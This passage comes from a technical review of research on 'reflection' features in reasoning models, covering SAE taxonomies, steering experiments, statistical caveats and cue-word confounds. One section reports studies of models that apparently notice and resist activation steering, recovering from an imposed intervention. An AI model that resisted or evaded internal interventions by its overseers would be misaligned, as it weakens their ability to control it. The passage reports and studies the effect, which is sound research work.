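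OpenAI's o4-mini then read 100 of each group's strongest examples and 100 random ones, and named the group. The resulting taxonomy covers everything the reasoning model does in its traces, not just one behaviour. The final taxonomies use dictionaries of 5 to 15 entries because larger ones added little.

All four distilled R1 models have at least one group that involves checking or pausing:

| Model | Entries | Group | A sentence where it is strongest |
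|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 15 | Reevaluation Signals | "Wait, but wait." |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15 | Self-Checking | "Wait, hold on, is that correct?" |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15 | Result Confirmation | "That seems right." |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5 | Metacognitive Markers | "Hmm, I'm a bit rusty on this" |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15 | Verifying Intermediate Results | "Hmm, that seems correct." |

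Strikingly, reflection emerges as one of only 15 groups, even though the grouping used neither GPT-5's labels nor a list of cue words. But the examples consist almost entirely of stock phrases, and in the 8B Llama model, "is that correct?" and "That seems right" are in separate groups although both concern an earlier step.

The taxonomies for four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, contain no group for self-checking. The closest is "Evaluating Options" in the 32B model's taxonomy, which covers sentences where the model weighs up a possible answer. These models may check their work less often, or in less distinctive language. The taxonomies also have so few groups that a model could sometimes check its work without self-checking getting its own group.

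To test whether the groups depend on chance, the team trained one SAE, for the 7B Open-Reasoner-Zero model, five times from different random starting points. On average, 93% of features had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with about 30% for large SAEs. But the team also found that directions within a single dictionary usually had cosine similarities close to 1. If that was true of this SAE, almost any two features would have passed the 0.7 threshold, whether or not they represented the same behaviour. Similarities that high also violate the first condition of the RISE theorem.

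The names have better support. A person named the same model's 15 groups without having seen o4-mini's names. Eight of the person's names matched o4-mini's, and six partly matched. Where they differed, the person tended to name the subject matter, such as calculating physical properties, while o4-mini named a reasoning operation, such as applying known formulas.

Even a single sentence may be too short to capture reflection. In the robe problem, the sentence that opens R1's check would fit Self-Checking, but the rereading and the second addition would probably be grouped with restating the question and arithmetic. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trains SAEs on longer chunks of text and reports that one version detects reasoning even when familiar cue words are absent.

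## What happens when a reflection feature is amplified or suppressed?

Amplifying a reflection feature usually makes a reasoning-trained model write a longer trace. For example, the number of reflection steps rose steadily with the steering strength of RISE's reflection vector. It is much less clear that the extra text improves the answers. Suppressing a feature can also lengthen a trace.

### Accuracy and length at strength 2

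Galichin and colleagues steered R1-Distill-Llama-8B with each of their 46 hand-picked features, one at a time, and measured how the accuracy of single responses on MATH-500 changed. They then kept the nine features that gave the highest accuracy, along with feature 3942, which made responses much shorter with little loss of accuracy.

They then tested these ten features on AIME 2024 (30 problems), MATH-500 (500 problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 questions). The steering strength was 2. The model answered each problem four times, and its most common answer counted. The table gives accuracy, with the average trace length in tokens in brackets:

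| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12,400) | 93.2% (3,900) | 50.0% (7,900) |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% (12,000) | 95.0% (3,600) | 53.0% (7,500) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14,100) | 94.0% (4,700) | 51.0% (9,000) |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7% (14,700) | 95.4% (4,100) | 52.0% (8,500) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11,100) | 93.0% (3,400) | 46.5% (6,700) |

Galichin and colleagues write that seven of the ten features consistently improved performance and reasoning depth. Of the seven features they give figures for, only five raised accuracy and lengthened traces on every benchmark. Feature 3942 lowered accuracy on two benchmarks, and feature 61104 shortened traces on all three.

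The paper's abstract reports a 2.2-point gain in accuracy and traces that are 20.5% longer. Both figures come from MATH-500, but from different features. Feature 4395 raised accuracy by 2.2 points and lengthened traces by only 5%, while feature 16778 raised accuracy by 0.8 points and lengthened traces by 20.5%.

Steering with either of the two features labelled as reflection, 4395 and 46691, lengthened traces by 13% to 19% on AIME and by 1% to 8% on the other two benchmarks. In the paper's sample problem, the same polar-coordinates question as in the RISE tests, steering lengthened the trace from about 1,500 tokens to 2,000. Near the end, the model wrote "I think I've covered all the bases here" and listed the checks it had made. Steering didn't change the answer. The benchmark results measure length rather than the number of checks, so they don't show how much of the extra text was reflection.

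### How much of the gain could be chance?

The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME with feature 61104, is a rise from 16 solved problems to 20. If the steered model still solved all of the original 16, only four results changed, and chance alone would move all four in the same direction one time in eight. If it lost some of the original 16, the evidence is weaker. Feature 61104 was also the best of the seven features on this test, and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. Longer thinking can't explain the gain, because the traces with this feature were slightly shorter.

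A gain of 2.2 points on MATH-500 is 11 problems. If the steered model solved 11 problems that the unsteered model missed, and still solved all the others it had solved, a gain that large would be very unlikely by chance. If it solved 20 new problems but failed nine that the unsteered model had solved, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

However, Galichin and colleagues had also used MATH-500 to choose the features. Of the 46 they started with, nine raised accuracy by at least 0.5 points, 29 left it unchanged or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by more, up to 4 points. If we assume, for illustration, that none of the 46 had any effect and that scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, about 14 would gain at least 0.5 points and about one would lose more than 2. Chance could therefore account for the nine improvements.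 The eight larger losses are harder to attribute to chance, unless the unsteered run happened to score unusually well.

AIME and GPQA Diamond were not used to choose the features, so they are a fairer test. Steering with each of the seven features raised the model's score on AIME, and six of the seven raised it on GPQA Diamond. That pattern is more convincing than any single gain, but all seven comparisons on a benchmark use the same unsteered score. If the unsteered model happened to solve two fewer problems than usual in that run, every feature would look better.

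The unsteered scores differ between versions of the paper by Galichin and colleagues. An earlier version, from March 2025, used single responses instead of a majority vote, and the unsteered model scored 54.0% on GPQA Diamond. In the later version it scored 50.0%, even though majority voting usually raises scores. This 4-point difference is as large as the best GPQA gain from steering in the later version.

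The earlier version also tested different features. Feature 15136 raised AIME accuracy the most, from 46.6% to 60.0%, but lowered accuracy on the other two benchmarks. All four features in that version's results table lengthened the traces on every benchmark. So across both versions, the effect on length is more consistent than the effect on accuracy.

The conference version compares steering with no steering, but not with steering random features at the same strength. That control matters because, in the tests of Integrated Policy Gradient, even amplifying random components raised the AIME score by two problems.

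### Features with opposite effects on "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues steered the same distilled model with features from their crosscoder. They sampled 100 MATH-500 problems on which the model had written "wait" without steering. It had solved 81 of them. They then steered with four features, one at a time:

| Feature | Estimated effect on the probability of "wait" | Accuracy | Median change in length |
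|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81% | – |
| 188 | Lowers it | 84% | +28% |
| 744 | Lowers it | 81% | +39% |
| 25929 | Lowers it | 79% | +21% |
| 31748 | Raises it | 61% | +45% |

Their steering formula scales the push to the size of the activation:

x′ = x + α · (‖x‖ / ‖v‖) · v

Here v is the feature's direction and α is the steering strength. At α = 1.5, the added vector is 1.5 times as long as the activation x. If x is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and v is (0, 0, 1), then the steered activation x′ is (3, 4, 7.5). Steering this strongly for the whole response damaged the text, so the researchers steered only the first 100 tokens.

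Completions grew by a median of 310 to 526 tokens even though the steering was applied only briefly at the start, so most of the extra text came after it had stopped. By then, the steering could affect the model only through the words already written and the altered activations stored with them. Brief steering at the start can therefore change the length of a whole response without any continuing effect on how the model reasons.

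Three of the features were among those estimated to suppress "wait", but they still made completions longer. On a sample problem about three primes that add up to 100, steering with the four features made the model return to its first approach, recall irrelevant facts, keep writing that it didn't know, or move to a conclusion, depending on the feature. Any of these can make a completion longer, so extra length isn't good evidence of more reflection.

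Accuracy with each of the three suppressing features was within 3 points of the unsteered score, a difference well within chance for 100 problems. With feature 31748, the only one of the four that promotes "wait", accuracy fell by 20 points, which is too much to attribute to chance.

Ma and colleagues found larger losses in accuracy in Gemma-3-12B, a model not trained for reasoning. They used Galichin and colleagues' steering formula, also at strength 2. Steering with the three features that did not raise accuracy on AIME lowered accuracy on GPQA from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% or 13.6%, depending on the feature.

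GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The two lowest scores are below that, which suggests the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. A strength of 2 may be too high for these features. Galichin and colleagues chose it after trying a range of strengths on their own model, whereas Ma and colleagues tried only 0 and 2.

Ma and colleagues don't treat accuracy under steering as a reliable test of whether a feature encodes reasoning, because simple interventions on the words a model writes can also raise benchmark scores. One of these, budget forcing, adds "wait" when the model is about to finish, so that it continues.

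Fang and colleagues tested whether steering can correct wrong answers, using budget forcing as a baseline. They collected incorrect responses from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, added "wait" to the end of each trace and steered what followed. A small trained network chose the feature from a set of 15, three for each of their five strategies. Steering corrected 33% of the wrong MATH-500 responses, compared with 21% for "wait" alone. The corresponding figures were 12% and 6% on GPQA, and 6% and 1% on AIME 2025.

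This is better evidence that steering can help, because steering outperformed a control that also lengthens the trace. But the test included only wrong answers, so changing an answer could never do harm. In ordinary use, the same steering might also make the model abandon correct answers. The 15 features also cover planning and rereading the problem, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to reflection.

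### What suppression does

If a feature supports reflection, suppressing it should reduce the number of checks. Fang and colleagues tried this with their feature for multi-perspective verification. They subtracted its direction at every token while R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved the AIME 2024 problems:

| Measure | No steering | Feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Verifications per response | 13 | 9 |
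| Trace length in tokens | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Accuracy | 46.7% | 43.3% |

Suppression reduced verification by about 30% and length by 14%. Shorter traces leave less room for checks, but that explains only part of the change, because verifications per 1,000 tokens also fell by about a fifth, from 0.93 to 0.75. Accuracy dropped by one problem out of 30, which is too small a difference to show whether the lost checks had been useful. Fang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and suggest that suppressing a strategy throughout a response may be too crude, since some checks are worth making.

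Cheng and colleagues got a very different result when they suppressed the three features with the most total activation in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They multiplied the feature's activation by 1 − α, with α between 0.1 and 1, and did so only while the model was writing its trace. They then counted 16 markers, including "wait", "hmm" and "let me":

| Feature suppressed | Change in markers per 1,000 tokens | Change in output length | Change in share of distinct words |
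|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +34.2 | +454% | −63% |
| 4416 | −19.4 | +410% | −37% |
| 8893 | −4.3 | +107% | −42% |

Suppressing feature 28634 made the output about five and a half times as long, and phrases such as "wait" appeared much more often. Cheng and colleagues describe the text as repetitive and uninformative. A reader who counted only cue words and tokens would conclude that suppressing this feature made the model reflect more.

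The share of distinct words falls in any long text as common words recur, so the fall here is weaker evidence of repetition than it looks. If the output is 5.5 times as long and the share is 37% of its original value, the model used about twice as many distinct words. For feature 8893, the output is twice as long but has only about a fifth more distinct words by the same calculation, which is a clearer sign of repetition.

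Cheng and colleagues associate feature 4416 with exploration and self-correction. Suppressing it reduced the number of markers per 1,000 tokens, as expected, but also made the output five times as long.

Cheng and colleagues interpret the long outputs as compensation, in which the model produces more thinking phrases to keep going when a core reasoning feature is blocked. A simpler possibility is that suppression damaged the model's ability to finish, so it kept writing. The model also nearly stopped producing boxed answers, which fits this second explanation. Suppressing other features with similarly large activations would help to distinguish the two.

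### When steering is too strong

Strong amplification can also make a model repeat itself. When Troitskii and colleagues amplified features that promote "wait", many of them quickly caused the model to produce strings such as "wait wait wait". Pushing the same features in the opposite direction made the word disappear. The researchers suspect that these features contribute to the word itself, and are unsure whether the features can trigger any particular kind of reasoning.

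Strong steering can reverse the expected effect. On one sample problem, amplifying the features that promote "wait" slightly delayed the word on average, when it should have made it appear sooner. The researchers attribute this to oversteering. They had selected these features by estimating the effect of removing a feature's ordinary activation, which gives little information about the effect of adding a vector as long as the activation itself.

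Goodfire noticed two further problems when steering the full R1 model. One was that Goodfire's usual method, steering from the first token of the response, failed. Goodfire had to wait until R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…" before steering it.

More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire hypothesizes that such openings were so common in R1's training that the model treats them as part of the prompt. As evidence, it found tokens with unusually large activations near the end of the opening. Such tokens normally occur at the start of a response, so R1 may treat its response as starting only after the opening.

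The large activations might also weaken steering more directly. Adding a vector of length 10 greatly changes an activation of length 20, but barely changes the direction of one of length 1,000. Steering would therefore be weak at the tokens with large activations, though not throughout the opening.

The other problem appeared when Goodfire increased the steering strength. In an ordinary model, amplifying a feature for dogs produces more and more text about dogs until the output becomes incoherent. With some features in R1, the steered behaviour appeared at first, but at higher strengths R1 went back to answering normally. It became incoherent only when Goodfire raised the strength further.

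Goodfire demonstrated the two problems using a division feature on the question "What is 1024 times 2?" and a quick-answer feature on a question about the meaning of life. Neither is a reflection feature. Goodfire had not systematically studied how often either problem occurs or what causes it.

Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 returns to normal because it implicitly detects that its activations are too disturbed, then stops and corrects course. Goodfire suggests that reasoning training might encourage this, because such a model often has to detect that an approach isn't working and backtrack.

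Some other evidence suggests that reasoning-trained models are harder to steer. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* found that a direction that steers Llama can fail to give similar control over R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The test used a direction of fixed size, so the distilled model might only need stronger steering. The result could occur even if the model can't notice steering.

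### Do models notice that something is steering them?

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied a similar effect in Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning-trained model. They asked it to explain things such as how to calculate a probability while amplifying an unrelated feature on every token. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that the model's first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100.

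In one response, steering with a feature for body positions made the model explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again while the steering continued. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75.

A language model judge counted a new attempt only when the model being tested explicitly said it was starting over. Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all steered responses. Four smaller models corrected themselves successfully less than 1% of the time. Without steering, no model started over in any of 7,892 responses.

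The researchers then looked for SAE features involved in these corrections. They identified 26 by comparing feature activations when each answer was paired with its own question and when it was paired with a different one. Setting all 26 to zero lowered the rate of successful correction from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activation gave a rate of 4.2%, a difference from 3.8% that was within the margin of error. On 20 new prompts, removing the 26 features cut the rate by between 30% and 45%.

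The random-feature control makes this a stronger causal result than most of the steering experiments on reflection. But removing the 26 features left nearly three-quarters of the successful corrections in place, so much of the behaviour must depend on something else. About half of the features are more active on off-topic answers and half on answers that match the question, and removing either half reduced correction by a similar amount. McKenzie and colleagues therefore don't claim to have found a mechanism that monitors for errors.

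These results weaken Goodfire's hypothesis by showing that a model can recover from steering without reasoning training, though it rarely does, and that a model can recognise a problem without detecting any disturbance in its activations.

As a control, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic steered responses and had the model continue them without steering. The unsteered model restarted its answer in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% when it was steered on the same source prompts. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones. This suggests that reading its own off-topic text can be enough to make the model correct itself, and that continued steering makes it do so less often and less successfully.

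It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after correcting itself while the steering is still active. McKenzie and colleagues found that steered text scored 8.7 for relevance with nothing on topic before it, 30.4 after a clean on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model had corrected itself. They conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5.

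The other half could involve some internal resistance to steering, but selection may explain part of it. The researchers took the third kind of text only from 447 successful corrections, but did not select the other two kinds for success.

The effect of steering strength only partly matches what Goodfire saw. In Llama-3.3-70B, successful corrections were most common at a strength slightly below the usual setting, and stronger steering led to repetition, which fits Goodfire's observation that recovery comes before incoherence. But the model restarted in at most 2.7% of responses in this test, whereas R1 seemed to return to normal routinely with some features. R1 may also have recovered without any explicit sign in its output, which McKenzie and colleagues' measure would miss.

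Training a model on examples of self-correction can make it correct itself more often without making its corrections more successful. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples in which a response goes off topic, admits the mistake and then answers properly. When they included more of these examples, the model restarted more often when steered, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. They tried only one training recipe, but a distilled model also learns to write "wait" from examples, so it might learn to write the word more readily than it learns to correct its mistakes.

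When McKenzie and colleagues steered a model with features unrelated to self-correction, the share of responses in which it restarted rose from zero to 7.4%. A reasoning-trained model restarts far more readily, so amplifying almost any feature might disturb its text enough to produce extra checks. To show that a reflection feature has a specific effect, researchers would need to amplify unrelated features by a similar amount and count the checks in those traces too.

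Disturbance is a harder explanation to support when steering can both add and remove checks. Disturbance alone should add checks even when a feature is suppressed, but subtracting Fang and colleagues' verification feature removed some, and RISE's reflection vector reduced the number of checks in one direction and increased it in the other.

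## Do the features track reflection, or only its typical words?

Steering alone can't establish what a feature represents, because a direction that makes a model write "wait" more often can lead it to check its work more simply by adding the word. The word can also appear without the behaviour. When Cheng and colleagues suppressed feature 28634, the model wrote "wait" more often but made no real progress.

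Ma and colleagues (ICML 2026) suspect that most features selected for reasoning respond to its vocabulary and style. They tested each feature by trying to make it active on text without reasoning and inactive on text with reasoning. None of the features that went through the whole procedure met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

### Three criteria, three tests

Each of the definition's three criteria has its own test:

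| Criterion | What the feature must do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning specificity | Activate reliably on reasoning in many subjects, and much less on other text | Compare its activations on reasoning traces and web text |
| Non-spurious correlation | Stay inactive on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning | Insert its favourite tokens into web text |
| Semantic invariance | Stay about as active when someone rewords the reasoning | Have a language model write counterexamples |

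"Reasoning" here includes logical deduction, counterfactual reasoning and deliberative planning, so reflection is only one of the behaviours that could qualify.

Ma's team ran the token-insertion test on the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. Only features that barely responded went on to the counterexample test.

### Why sparsity could favour a cue word

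Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to learn cue words. They model an activation on reasoning text as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue, which always has strength a. The random vector g represents the content of the reasoning, which differs from case to case. Its average squared length is 1, and it is spread evenly over m other directions.

The SAE in this model has an ideal dictionary W, with one entry for the cue and one for each of the m content directions, all at right angles. Its code z minimises the usual sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty:

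‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

Because the entries are at right angles, each one can be solved separately. If xᵢ is the component of h along entry i, the best code moves xᵢ towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that to begin with:

zᵢ = sign(xᵢ) · max(|xᵢ| − λ/2, 0)

Suppose the cue and the content both have strength 1 and λ is 0.5, so every component shrinks by 0.25. The cue falls to 0.75 and keeps 0.75², or 56%, of its energy (squared length). The content starts with the same energy on average but divides it among many components. With 16 directions, a typical component is 0.25, which is at the threshold for removal. With 144, a typical component is 0.083, and the penalty removes nearly all of them.

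The theorem puts an upper limit on the content energy that survives:

energy kept ≤ b² · 2φ(u) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The proof also contains an exact formula, which gives much lower values:

| Directions the content is spread over | u | Upper limit on energy kept | Exact energy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 144 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

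The cue keeps 56% in both cases. A Top-K autoencoder has a similar effect but doesn't shrink the components it keeps. It keeps the cue in full if the cue is among the K largest components, and it keeps at most (K/m)(2 ln(2m) + 2) of the content energy, which is 19% for K = 2 and m = 144 directions.

In the theorem, v₁ can be any direction that recurs with a steady strength, whether or not it represents a word. If a model had an internal state for "I am checking an earlier step" that looked the same in every check, that state would be v₁ and the SAE would preserve it. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could lose reflection if reflection looks different each time, but it doesn't show whether this is true of real models.

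The theorem also assumes a dictionary fixed in advance. A trained SAE with 65,536 entries could learn one entry for each common kind of content, so that a typical check would need only a few entries. Ma and colleagues call their analysis stylised and don't offer it as a full account of how SAEs train.

### Inserting the trigger words

For the insertion test, the team listed the tokens, token pairs and token triples on which each feature was most active in the reasoning text. They then added a few of these tokens to each of 500 web passages, all 64 tokens long, and measured how much the feature's highest activation rose.

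The researchers tried eight ways of adding the tokens to a passage, including putting three at the start, scattering them throughout, replacing random words with them, and inserting two pairs or one triple. They classified each feature by the method that had the largest effect on it. A Cohen's d of at least 0.8 counted as large, 0.5 to 0.8 as medium, and 0.2 to 0.5 as small. If the largest effect was below 0.2, they called the feature "context-dependent".

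In the 14 main combinations, insertion had at least a small effect on 45% to 90% of the 100 candidates. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, the range was 59% to 94%. In eight further combinations, which used other models or other ways of ranking the features, it was 43% to 96%.

One of the models was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with Galichin and colleagues' SAE. Its 100 candidates divided as follows:

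| Effect of the inserted tokens | Features chosen with maths traces | Features chosen with general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 46 | 25 |
| Medium | 12 | 14 |
| Small | 19 | 20 |
| Negligible | 23 | 41 |

So 77 features responded in one case and 59 in the other. These totals include real but small effects. If activations were normally distributed, a d of 0.2 would mean that a passage with the tokens scores higher than one without them in 56% of random pairs, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For a d of 0.8, it would be 71%. Without the small effects, the totals fall to 58 and 39.

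The class of small effects matters even more in some other models. In Gemma-2-2B, 56 of the 100 features chosen with maths traces responded to insertion, but 36 of the effects were small and only two were large. A feature that responds slightly to a word may respond much more to something else.

A few features with very large activations can raise the mean, so it can overstate how well insertion reproduces the response to reasoning. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, insertion raised the candidates' mean activation on web text from 417 to 550, almost the 558 they reach on maths traces. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on the traces, which suggests that insertion typically reproduced a smaller part of the response.

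The team also measured, without inserting any text, the share of each feature's total activation that falls on its 30 strongest tokens. In the distilled model, this share averaged 57% for the features chosen with maths traces and 69% for those chosen with general questions. Even in real reasoning text, then, these features' activation is concentrated on a small vocabulary, though a good part of it falls on other tokens.

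### What an inserted "wait" means to the model

A feature that responds to an inserted word doesn't necessarily detect only that word. A transformer's activation at a token depends on that token and the ones before it. If a passage opens with "Wait", the model can't yet distinguish "Wait, let me make sure" from "Wait for me at the station". A feature for an approaching change of mind could reasonably activate there and switch off once the next words made the meaning clear.

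The test uses only the highest value in each passage, so it would count this brief activation in full. The position of the tokens also matters. In one Gemma-3-12B combination, putting them at the very start was the most effective method for about 70% of the features, and tokens there have no earlier text to clarify their meaning.

The inserted words may also suggest the behaviour itself. A reader who sees "Wait" in the middle of a gardening article might think the writer is hesitating, and a model might represent the passage the same way. A feature that responds to such a passage fails under Ma and colleagues' definition, because the text contains no actual reasoning. But the feature would be tracking apparent hesitation, not just the spelling of a word.

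The comparison also lacks a control with random words. The baseline is the unaltered passage, so part of the rise could come from the disruption caused by inserting any three tokens. Inserting another feature's typical tokens instead would show how much.

### Counterexamples from a language model

The features that barely responded to insertion might still depend on something subtler than single words, such as a style of writing. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro each feature's strongest tokens and passages, and asked what pattern the feature might be detecting. Gemini wrote five passages that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five that contained reasoning but not the pattern.

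The thresholds were strict. If a feature's highest activation on reasoning text was 20, a passage without reasoning counted as a false positive only if it activated the feature above 10, and a passage with reasoning counted as a false negative only if the activation stayed below 1. Gemini could revise its guess and try again for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three valid examples of each kind.

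The team examined up to 20 features per combination, 248 in all, and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. For the distilled model, they examined 40 features, and Gemini classified all of them as responding to something other than reasoning, 33 with high confidence.

Feature 14872 in Gemma-3-4B is an example of these failures. It is active in a passage that divides 17 sweets between two children, where the model writes that it should consider the division and that it can't give away half a sweet. It is also strongly active on a passage that begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated." But it is inactive when the sweets problem is reworded without the first person, even though the new version does the same division ("17 over 2 makes 8, leaving 1 behind").

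Gemini concluded that the feature detects "I" together with words such as "need" and "should". The reworded sum is strong evidence for this, because only the phrasing changed and the calculation stayed the same.

The passage about tyres is weaker evidence. The writer plans to look up the recommended pressure, work out which tyre is low and then add air. The paper's definition of reasoning includes deliberative planning, so a feature for planning should be active on this passage. The same problem affects a false positive for feature 4510, in which a prisoner works out how to reach a ventilation shaft before the guards return.

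Some of the reworded passages also lost part of their meaning. Feature 491 is active where a model plans how to answer a question about the ethics of AI, but one of its paraphrases only states that ethical risks are greatest when developers collect data. That paraphrase contains no plan, so the feature may be correctly inactive on it.

A feature is also more likely to fail a search for errors than a test of its accuracy. Gemini gets 50 attempts at a false positive over ten rounds, so a good reflection feature that misfired on one in ten of these specially written passages would produce about five, more than the three needed. But the actual features failed faster. In the team's count of 153 features, 75% reached three failures of each kind within two rounds, or ten attempts at each. For those features, at least three in ten attempts therefore succeeded, which is a high error rate even for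 examples written to cause errors.

### Were the candidates reflection features?

It is unclear how many of the candidate reasoning features were related to reflection specifically, because Ma and colleagues cut every text to 64 tokens before choosing them. That is less than 2% of the distilled Llama model's average trace on MATH-500. In its first 64 tokens, a model usually only restates the problem and announces a plan, so it seldom has an earlier step to check.

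The features they describe fit this, since many respond to openings such as "Let's break down", "Alright, so" and "We are given". In the Gemma-3-4B combination that the paper documents in detail, one feature responds to "First, I need to" and another to the comma before "I need to". A feature that activates only when a model casts doubt on a result 2,000 tokens into a trace would barely activate in these samples, so it would not reach the top 100.

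Ma's team chose its candidates by Cohen's d, so it did not test, as a group, the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues had picked by ReasonScore and by hand. Many of the 46 would probably respond if someone inserted ReasonScore's cue words. They might do better with reworded checks, but only a direct test could show that.

Only two of the 22 combinations used a reasoning-trained model. The others used Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, which are less likely to have developed a feature for reflection. But the distilled reasoning model did no better in the last test, where none of its 40 features passed.

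Ma and colleagues allow that a model may spread reasoning over many features, none of which would pass their test alone, and that a single feature may respond both to a cue and to the reasoning that goes with it. They recommend treating a difference in activation as a hypothesis and testing it with reworded passages before naming the feature. Their results support this advice well, but give much less support to the stronger claim that SAEs contain nothing specific to reflection.

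### Does raising the words' logits work as well?

If a feature only promoted certain words, promoting those words directly should have the same effect. Fang and colleagues tested this with a baseline they call logit boosting. At each step, they raised the logits of a strategy's keywords, such as "earlier" and "previous" for backtracking, without changing the model's activations. Language models then judged whether the strategy appeared more often than with no intervention.

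On 200 AIME responses per model, boosting succeeded in an average of 41% of cases and steering with an SAE feature in 76%:

| Strategy | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, boosting | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, feature | Qwen3-8B, boosting | Qwen3-8B, feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem understanding | 21% | 88% | 44% | 92% |
| Procedural planning | 49% | 86% | 61% | 92% |
| Backtracking | 30% | 69% | 39% | 78% |
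| Multi-perspective verification | 27% | 76% | 49% | 70% |
| Hypothesis reasoning | 32% | 41% | 56% | 65% |

The gap was about as large on GPQA's science questions, at 49% for boosting and 87% for the features. GPT-4o had helped to select the features, so its judgements might have been biased towards them. But when the researchers excluded GPT-4o and required the other two judges to agree, the AIME averages were still 37% for boosting and 72% for the features.

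The gap is smallest for hypothesis reasoning, whose keywords include "suppose", "assume" and "if". Writing "suppose" almost forces a model to state an assumption next, while writing "another" or "case" restricts what follows much less.

An example from the paper shows the difference. Without steering, the model tests values of m one by one to find an expression with four prime factors, and decides to check m = 132 again. With boosting for verification, it writes "let me check m=another value", which contains the keyword, but it keeps testing values as before. With the SAE feature, it writes "Alternatively, maybe I can think of another approach" and considers whether the problem resembles Euler's formula for generating primes.

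Fang and colleagues conclude that their features encode the strategy at a deeper level than its keywords. The comparison rules out the simplest account, in which each feature works only by promoting the four or five words on its list. But none of the lists includes "wait" or "alternatively", and the steered continuation in the example opens with "Alternatively". The feature may therefore have worked by promoting more effective words than the ones the researchers promoted.

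The choice of layer makes this likely. Steering in the last layer is a kind of logit boosting, except that it changes every token's logit by a different amount. In the earlier toy vocabulary, it would raise "earlier" more than "previous" and also lower "triangle", whereas boosting would raise only the two keywords. The large gap between the methods could therefore just mean that a detailed pattern of word preferences controls a model better than a crude one.

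Tuning may also have favoured the features. The researchers adjusted the steering strength for each feature, but they don't give the size of the boost. The phrase "m=another value" suggests that the boost was strong enough to force a keyword into a place where it didn't fit.

Steering at a middle layer, where features were also effective for Qwen3-8B, would be a better test, because later layers could then use the direction for more than choosing words. If this outperformed adding the same feature's logit-lens values directly to the logits, that would be evidence of an effect beyond word choice.

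### Autoencoders trained on passages

A different reply to Ma's team is to change what the SAE takes as input. RISE does this with the line break after each reasoning step. *Beyond Token Scale*, from September 2026, uses the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens:

μ = (1/L) Σₜ hₜ

where L is the number of tokens in the chunk. Averaging weakens anything that appears only once. A direction with strength 10 on one token of a 128-token chunk, and 0 on the rest, has a strength of 0.08 in the average. A direction with strength 2 on every token keeps its strength of 2. In the terms of the theorem, this takes away much of the advantage of an isolated cue word. It doesn't affect a cue that runs through the whole chunk, such as a chatty style.

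The researchers trained three kinds of chunk-level SAE. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average of its input chunk. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which rewards encoding information that the two chunks share and does little to reward encoding exact wording. Joint-Chunk does both. For comparison, they trained two token-level SAEs, BatchTopK and Temporal. BatchTopK is a version of Top-K that sets its limit for a whole batch of tokens, and Temporal also encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar features.

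All five used layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the same billion tokens of text from the Pile, and 65,536 dictionary entries with an average of 128 active. A language model examined 1,000 random entries from each dictionary without being told which kind of dictionary they came from. It found that 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's entries and 17.2% of BatchTopK's had a shared meaning that wording or formatting couldn't explain.

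### Detecting backtracking without its cue words

The researchers tested whether these dictionaries could detect five relations in a text: causal mechanism, planning, backtracking, conditional assumption and induction. The paper illustrates the aim with "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which describes backtracking without using the word "wait", and "Please wait by the entrance", which uses the word but doesn't describe backtracking.

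The test had four stages:

1. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 passages for each relation, about 280 to 420 words long and on many subjects. Some contained cue words and others didn't.
2. Using 400 of these passages, the researchers chose one feature per relation from each dictionary. They looked for the largest gap between how often a feature was active on its own relation and how often it was active on the other relations or on ordinary text.
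3. They set each feature's detection cutoff so that at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents exceeded it, and then fixed both the feature and the cutoff.
4. DeepSeek rewrote each of the remaining 100 passages twice. The cue-free version kept the relation but removed the cue words and their close equivalents. The cue-only version kept the topic and some of the trigger words but replaced the events, so that the relation was gone.

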